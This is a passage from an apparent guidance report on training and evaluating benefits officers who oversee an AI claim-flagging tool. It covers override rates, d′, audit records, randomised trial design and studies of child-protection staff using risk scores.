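Aviation has a well-developed method for keeping instructors consistent. *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a report for EASA by Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024), describes an exercise in which 10 to 15 flight instructors watch the same recording of a simulator session and grade the pilots anonymously. The instructors discuss their differences before they see the official grades. This separates agreement among the instructors from alignment with the standard, since instructors can all agree and still be too lenient.

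Their example results show how far experienced instructors can differ. Only 46% gave a pilot the official grade for following procedures, and 43% gave a better one. On communication, only half gave the official grade, which was the lowest possible. But 97% gave one of the two lowest grades, so nearly all had recognised a problem. Ramsdale and colleagues suggest a target of 95% for the most important judgement, whether the pilot is competent to fly.

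The standard itself can drift if the same few people always set it. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) recommends rotating the people who write the official answers. It also advises against showing an instructor the same reference case twice within three years.

The benefits office has too few trainers for elaborate statistics, but twice a year each trainer could mark the same ten written decisions from earlier sessions and compare the marks with the answer key. Someone should also sit in on one of each trainer's sessions every year, because the marking won't show which trainers give hints.

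### Records for an auditor

An auditor should be able to pick any past wrong decision and find out what training the officer had received on that kind of claim, and which version of the tool the training covered.

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Case cards, including old versions | Whether each case matched the tool and the rules at the time |
| Session log with date, trainer, script version, cases and attendance | Whether two groups received equivalent training |
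| Test forms, officers' answers and marks | Whether officers met the standard |
| Extra practice and second tests | What happened after someone failed |
| Trainers' marking exercises | Whether trainers applied the same standard |
| Monthly decisions about errors | Whether mistakes in real claims led to new cases or repairs |
| Suspected leaks | Which test results to disregard |

US nuclear plants have to keep similar records for new operators. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, these include copies of the exams, each person's answers, the grading and any extra training. Plants must keep them for as long as the person holds a licence there. The benefits office could likewise keep an officer's training records for as long as the officer uses the tool. It should copy the tool's version, score and threshold onto the case card straight away, because the AI Act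 may require it to keep the system's logs for only six months.

These records name officers and list their mistakes, so they may seem to conflict with the promise not to use the case bank for discipline or performance reviews. The office can give auditors code numbers instead of names, and tell managers only who has passed and who needs more practice. But it can't ignore a failed test. Under the NRC's draft, staff who fail should stop doing the related work until they pass a new exam. A benefits office could instead have a colleague check the officer's decisions on that type of claim until the officer passes. The office should explain this in the written promise before anyone takes the first test.

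## Measuring whether judgement and overrides improved

Besides recording whether an officer passed a test, the office needs to know whether training improved decisions on real claims. The override rate is the easiest figure to check because the office can take it straight from its decision log, but on its own it can make the worse of two training programmes look better.

### Two programmes compared

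Suppose the benefits office tries two training programmes, A and B. It checks what officers did with one batch of 100 flagged claims before training and another batch of 100 after each programme. In each batch, the tool flagged 60 claims wrongly and 40 correctly.

| | Before training | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden (of 60) | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Right flags overridden (of 40) | 5 | 13 | 5 |
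| All overrides | 20 | 43 | 32 |
| Correct override rate | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| Mistaken override rate | 12.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| d′ | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 50 | 57 | 62 |

Programme A more than doubled the number of overrides, but some of the extra overrides were mistakes. The correct override rate is the share of wrong flags that officers override, and the mistaken override rate is the share of right flags that they override. Programme A raised both rates, while programme B raised only the correct override rate.

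The office can combine the two rates in d′ = z(H) − z(F), the measure of discrimination from the phishing and airport studies. Here H is the correct override rate and F is the mistaken override rate. For example, z(0.25) is −0.67, because a quarter of the bell curve lies more than 0.67 standard deviations below its middle. The three results are:

- Before training: z(0.25) − z(0.125) = −0.67 − (−1.15) = 0.48
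- After A: z(0.50) − z(0.325) = 0 − (−0.45) = 0.45
- After B: z(0.45) − z(0.125) = −0.13 − (−1.15) = 1.02

d′ comes from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who check AI outputs. In this model, each file leaves the officer with a stronger or weaker impression that the flag is wrong, and the officer overrides when the impression passes a personal cut-off. An officer who becomes more sceptical lowers the cut-off, which raises the override rates for both wrong and right flags and leaves d′ about the same, as happened after programme A. After programme B, wrong and right flags left more distinct impressions, perhaps because officers had learned which documents to look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that people have to find the relevant evidence before they can weigh it, and that poor attention,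 motivation or training can prevent this.

Officers still made more right decisions with programme A, 57 instead of 50, because they cleared 15 more wrongly flagged claims and dropped only eight more true cases. But if the office considers dropping a true case more than about 1.9 times (15 ÷ 8) as bad as penalising an innocent claimant, it was better off without the programme.

The number of right decisions is also a weak standard alone. An officer who cleared all 100 claims without opening a file would be right 60 times, more often than programme A's officers, but would let 40 serious errors through. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more careful method, which compares people's results with those a perfectly rational person would achieve on the same task. It measures two kinds of loss separately, one caused by following advice too often or too rarely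 and the other by failing to tell cases apart. To use this method, the office must first put a value on each kind of mistake.

Researchers often report simpler figures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI and eight measured how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure measures whether people were right to agree or to change their minds. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that the clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of cases, while the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely.

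When officers decide each claim twice, as they do in the training sessions, the office can use two measures that are more precise. Relative AI reliance is the share of claims on which officers switched to the right answer, counting only claims where they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which they kept their answer, counting only claims where they were right at first and the tool was wrong. Neither works for ordinary claims, because officers see the flag before they form a view.

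### An experiment in which accuracy rose without better discrimination

The car-price experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same problem in real data. Its 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. The simplest display showed only the AI's overall advice. The most detailed display added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with explanations of the advice and both verdicts.

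| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.31 | 0.38 |

With the richest display, participants mostly followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in d′ is well within what chance could produce. Their accuracy rose because the AI judged 75% of the cars correctly. Anyone who followed it every time would have beaten both groups. Looking only at correct decisions would therefore give the misleading impression that the display improved people's judgement.

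The benefits office's flags are right only 40% of the time, so the same change in behaviour would make decisions slightly worse there. If staff overrode the flags on the 100 flagged claims at the same rates as the participants, they would make about 53 right decisions with the plainest display and 52 with the richest.

Participants seem to have found it reassuring when the two separate verdicts agreed. On those cars, showing the verdicts cut the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25%, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The experiment tested displays rather than courses, but a course that mainly taught officers to appreciate the tool could have the same effect. The office would notice this only if it measured both override rates.

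### Missed claims and unchecked flags

These figures exclude the ten serious errors a month that the tool fails to flag. Programme B might make officers worse at finding those errors if careful work on flagged claims left less time for the 900 unflagged ones.

The office therefore also needs to measure the share of missed errors that officers stop and the share of sound unflagged claims that they stop by mistake. The second share has to stay very low, because wrongly stopping just 2% of the 890 sound claims would delay payments to about 18 people. The random audit finds too few missed errors to measure the first share, but tests and seeded cases can supply many more.

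To measure the correct override rate in ordinary work, the office also has to audit a random sample of flagged claims, including those on which the officer followed the tool. Suppose it learns that a flag was wrong only when an officer overrides it or the claimant wins an appeal, and a third of wrongly refused claimants appeal and win. Before training, the office would know about the 15 overridden flags and 15 of the other 45, and would calculate a correct override rate of 50%, when the true rate was 25%. After programme B, it would know about the 27 overridden flags and 11 of the other 33, and would calculate 71%, when the true rate was 45%.

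### A fair test

Comparing trained and untrained officers over the same months is better than comparing results before and after training, which can mislead if the tool, the claims or the benefit rules changed in the meantime. Most offices can't train everyone at once, so they can choose at random who goes first.

Suppose the larger benefits office has 60 officers in six teams. It picks three teams at random to train in March, and the others train in September. All six teams take parallel versions of a test in February, April and August, with the versions in different orders and claims the officers haven't seen before. The April test shows what officers learned, and the August test shows how much of it lasted. Between March and August, the office also seeds test claims into ordinary work to see whether officers apply what they learned when they are busy and don't know which claims are tests.

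Randomising whole teams is safer than randomising individual officers, because officers who sit together share advice. If half a team learned to check the dates on a payslip, the other half would soon hear about it, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, likewise suggest randomising groups or sites when decision-makers influence one another.

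The office should write down its main measure before the first test, or it may be tempted to pick whichever figure improved. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which teams have had the training. Any new version of the tool should reach all six teams on the same day. The office should count every officer in the group their team was drawn into, even those who missed the session. Conscientious officers are probably more likely to attend, so leaving out the absentees would make the programme look more effective than it was.

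Regulators face a similar choice about how much evidence to demand. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast checklists, which are simple but may not work, with tests of people's performance, which take a lot of resources. A staged rollout takes fewer resources than many such tests, since the office would have trained all six teams anyway.

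### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the office hopes to raise the correct override rate from 25% to 45%, as programme B did. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size and accepts a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of wrong-flag decisions that each group must make:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² / 0.20² ≈ 88

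The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.35 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.20 is the difference between them. Detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as many decisions.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but a cautious officer tends to be cautious every time. Ten decisions by one officer therefore provide less information than one decision by each of ten officers. If each officer decides ten wrongly flagged claims, and the correlation between decisions by the same officer is 0.1, the office has to multiply 88 by:

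1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This brings the requirement to about 168 decisions per group, or 17 officers with ten decisions each.

Officers on the same team may also make similar decisions, perhaps because they have the same supervisor. Suppose decisions by different officers on the same team have a correlation of only 0.02. With ten officers per team, the multiplier rises to 3.7 and the requirement to about 326 decisions, but three teams would supply only 300. With 20 wrongly flagged claims per officer, they would supply 600, and the requirement would rise to about 572. Even then, one unusual team among six could distort the result, so the office might want to run the test jointly with another office.

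Showing that discrimination improved takes more evidence, because d′ depends on two uncertain rates. In the invented comparison, programme B raised d′ by 0.55, but with 100 flagged claims before training and 100 after, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.85. Detecting that gain reliably would take roughly 480 flagged claims before training and 480 after, even if every decision were independent. A small office may have to combine results from several rounds of training to tell a programme like B from one like A.

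Missed claims are easier to measure with seeded cases. About four seeded misses per officer, with 30 officers per group, would be enough to detect the same rise from 25% to 45% in the share of missed errors that officers stop, if differences between teams were negligible. At one seeded miss per officer a month, that would take about four months.

### Behaviour that drifts with use

Officers' behaviour also changes as they get used to a tool, with or without training. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that assist human decisions and found that only 51 had dealt with this.

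They divide a tool's total effect into an immediate effect, which appears the first time someone uses it, and a habituation effect, which comes from repeated use. A tool could help at first and then do harm as people stop checking it. They also define a skilling effect, the change in people's unaided decisions after they have used the tool for a while and then lost access to it.

Many trials can't detect habituation properly because they randomise single decisions. For example, the software might show each officer the tool's output on a random half of their claims. Officers then see the output half as often as they would in normal use. If constant use would eventually make them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the tool, the increase in the trial would be only about 10 points.

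In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the resulting error in the estimated effect on accuracy, over a long trial, is:

bias = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

Here p is the share of decisions on which people see the output, μ is the share of outputs that are right, and β is the drift under constant use. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit by eight percentage points. The benefits office's flags are right only 40% of the time, so the bias is −0.5 × (−0.2) × 0.2 = +0.02, and a trial on flagged claims alone would overestimate the tool's benefit in constant use by two points.

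Wang and Baiocchi write about access to a tool, but a trial of training can go wrong in a similar way. If the office showed officers a reminder on half their claims, they would probably remember it on the other half too, and the reminder would seem to have little effect. Nor can the office give an officer a course for one claim and take it away for the next. Trials of training should therefore randomise officers or teams.

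Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects with a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. The design gives unbiased estimates but needs many participants. In their simulation of growing automation bias, the design became more accurate than randomising single decisions at about 175 decision-makers when the drift was 20 points, and at about 833 when the drift was 10. An office with 60 officers would do better with two groups of teams and repeated tests.

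Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular extra training as one possible remedy if a tool's initial benefit fades with use, but they did not test it.

### Two studies of child-protection workers

The best evidence on what experienced staff do with a tool in consequential work comes from two American child-protection agencies.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a risk score for each child, similar to the one used in Allegheny County. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

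When teams could see a family's scores, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the result for an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment met it. The improvement didn't come from following the scores, since teams investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better, because the children they didn't investigate came to less harm than uninvestigated children did when no score was available. Their notes also mentioned who had custody and what had changed in the family more often.

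The score helped workers partly by directing their attention to facts it didn't include, such as the content of the latest report. Measuring workers' agreement with the score would have missed this benefit.

The trial can't show whether training contributed, because the researchers randomised families rather than workers, so the same trained workers handled both groups. Before the trial, the workers had trained with examples of when not to rely on the score alone, which resembles own-case training. One example was a child with no previous record but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate by law. Another was a child with a long record whose latest report didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

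Randomising families also allows the kind of drift that Wang and Baiocchi describe. If workers learned from the scores and applied those lessons to families without scores, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills checked for this and found similar benefits in each of the first three quarters of the trial. This suggests little learning, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

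The other study deals more directly with overrides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a fault in the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline's tool. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared what staff did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

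Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled as mandatory investigations, but only 57% of those it labelled by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Of the reports they looked into, investigators then opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests the hotline staff had noticed real risks. They had no such success with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

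These results are more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on automation bias, but "wrong" here means that a score differed from what the model should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is safe. Staff could also look up the original records, which often contained the right information even when the tool had received a zero.

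De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say whether training would have helped, because they analysed past decisions and had no groups with different training. The staff had learned to screen reports before the county introduced the tool, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would catch the same mistakes. If newcomers don't, that would be a reason to train them to read the original records. The randomised online experiment on critical use tested training, but on novices and with no real child at risk.

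### What training can't fix

Officers may learn what a course teaches and still make the same decisions if they have no time to use it or are penalised for doing so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training people to oversee AI appear inconsistent. One reason may be that training supplies only part of what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the benefits office, these roughly mean that an officer can change the result, understands the tool and the claim, is in a fit state to act on that understanding, and wants to catch mistakes. A course mainly improves the second of these, the officer's understanding of the tool and the claim.

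Time pressure is the most familiar obstacle. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure and training among the influences on how much people rely on AI, and cites research linking harder tasks to over-reliance. The evidence is mixed, since time pressure made the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study less accurate but no more likely to abandon a right answer. Still, an officer who doesn't have time to open the payslip can't apply training on how to read it.

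Quotas and rankings based on claims closed can lower the scores of the officers who learned the most from training. An officer who decides 200 claims a month sees about 12 wrong flags. Raising the correct override rate from 25% to 45% means about 2.4 more overrides a month. If each takes an extra 20 minutes to find the evidence, write the reasons and get approval, the officer spends 48 more minutes on overrides, enough time for almost five ordinary claims.

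Penalties have a similar effect when they apply to only one kind of mistake. Suppose an officer is 70% sure that a flag is wrong. Overriding it is probably right, but if they would be reprimanded for a mistaken override but not for wrongly accepting a flag, following the tool is safer for them. In the Colorado trial, workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still made many, so an approval step need not stop people from using their judgement if supervisors are willing to agree.

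The office can check for these problems by comparing officers' test results with their decisions on seeded claims. Suppose officers override 45% of wrong flags and 12.5% of right ones in the test, which gives a d′ of 1.02.

| Overrides on seeded claims | d′ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of wrong flags, 5% of right flags | 0.97 | Officers can still tell the flags apart but are reluctant to override |
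| 25% of wrong flags, 12.5% of right flags | 0.48 | Officers are no longer telling the flags apart as well |

In the first case, the office should look at its penalties and approval rules, because another course would teach officers something they already know. In the second, officers may have forgotten the lesson or may lack the time to apply it. Retesting them in a quiet room would help show which. If they do well on the retest, the office should lower the daily target for a few randomly chosen teams and see whether their decisions on seeded claims improve.
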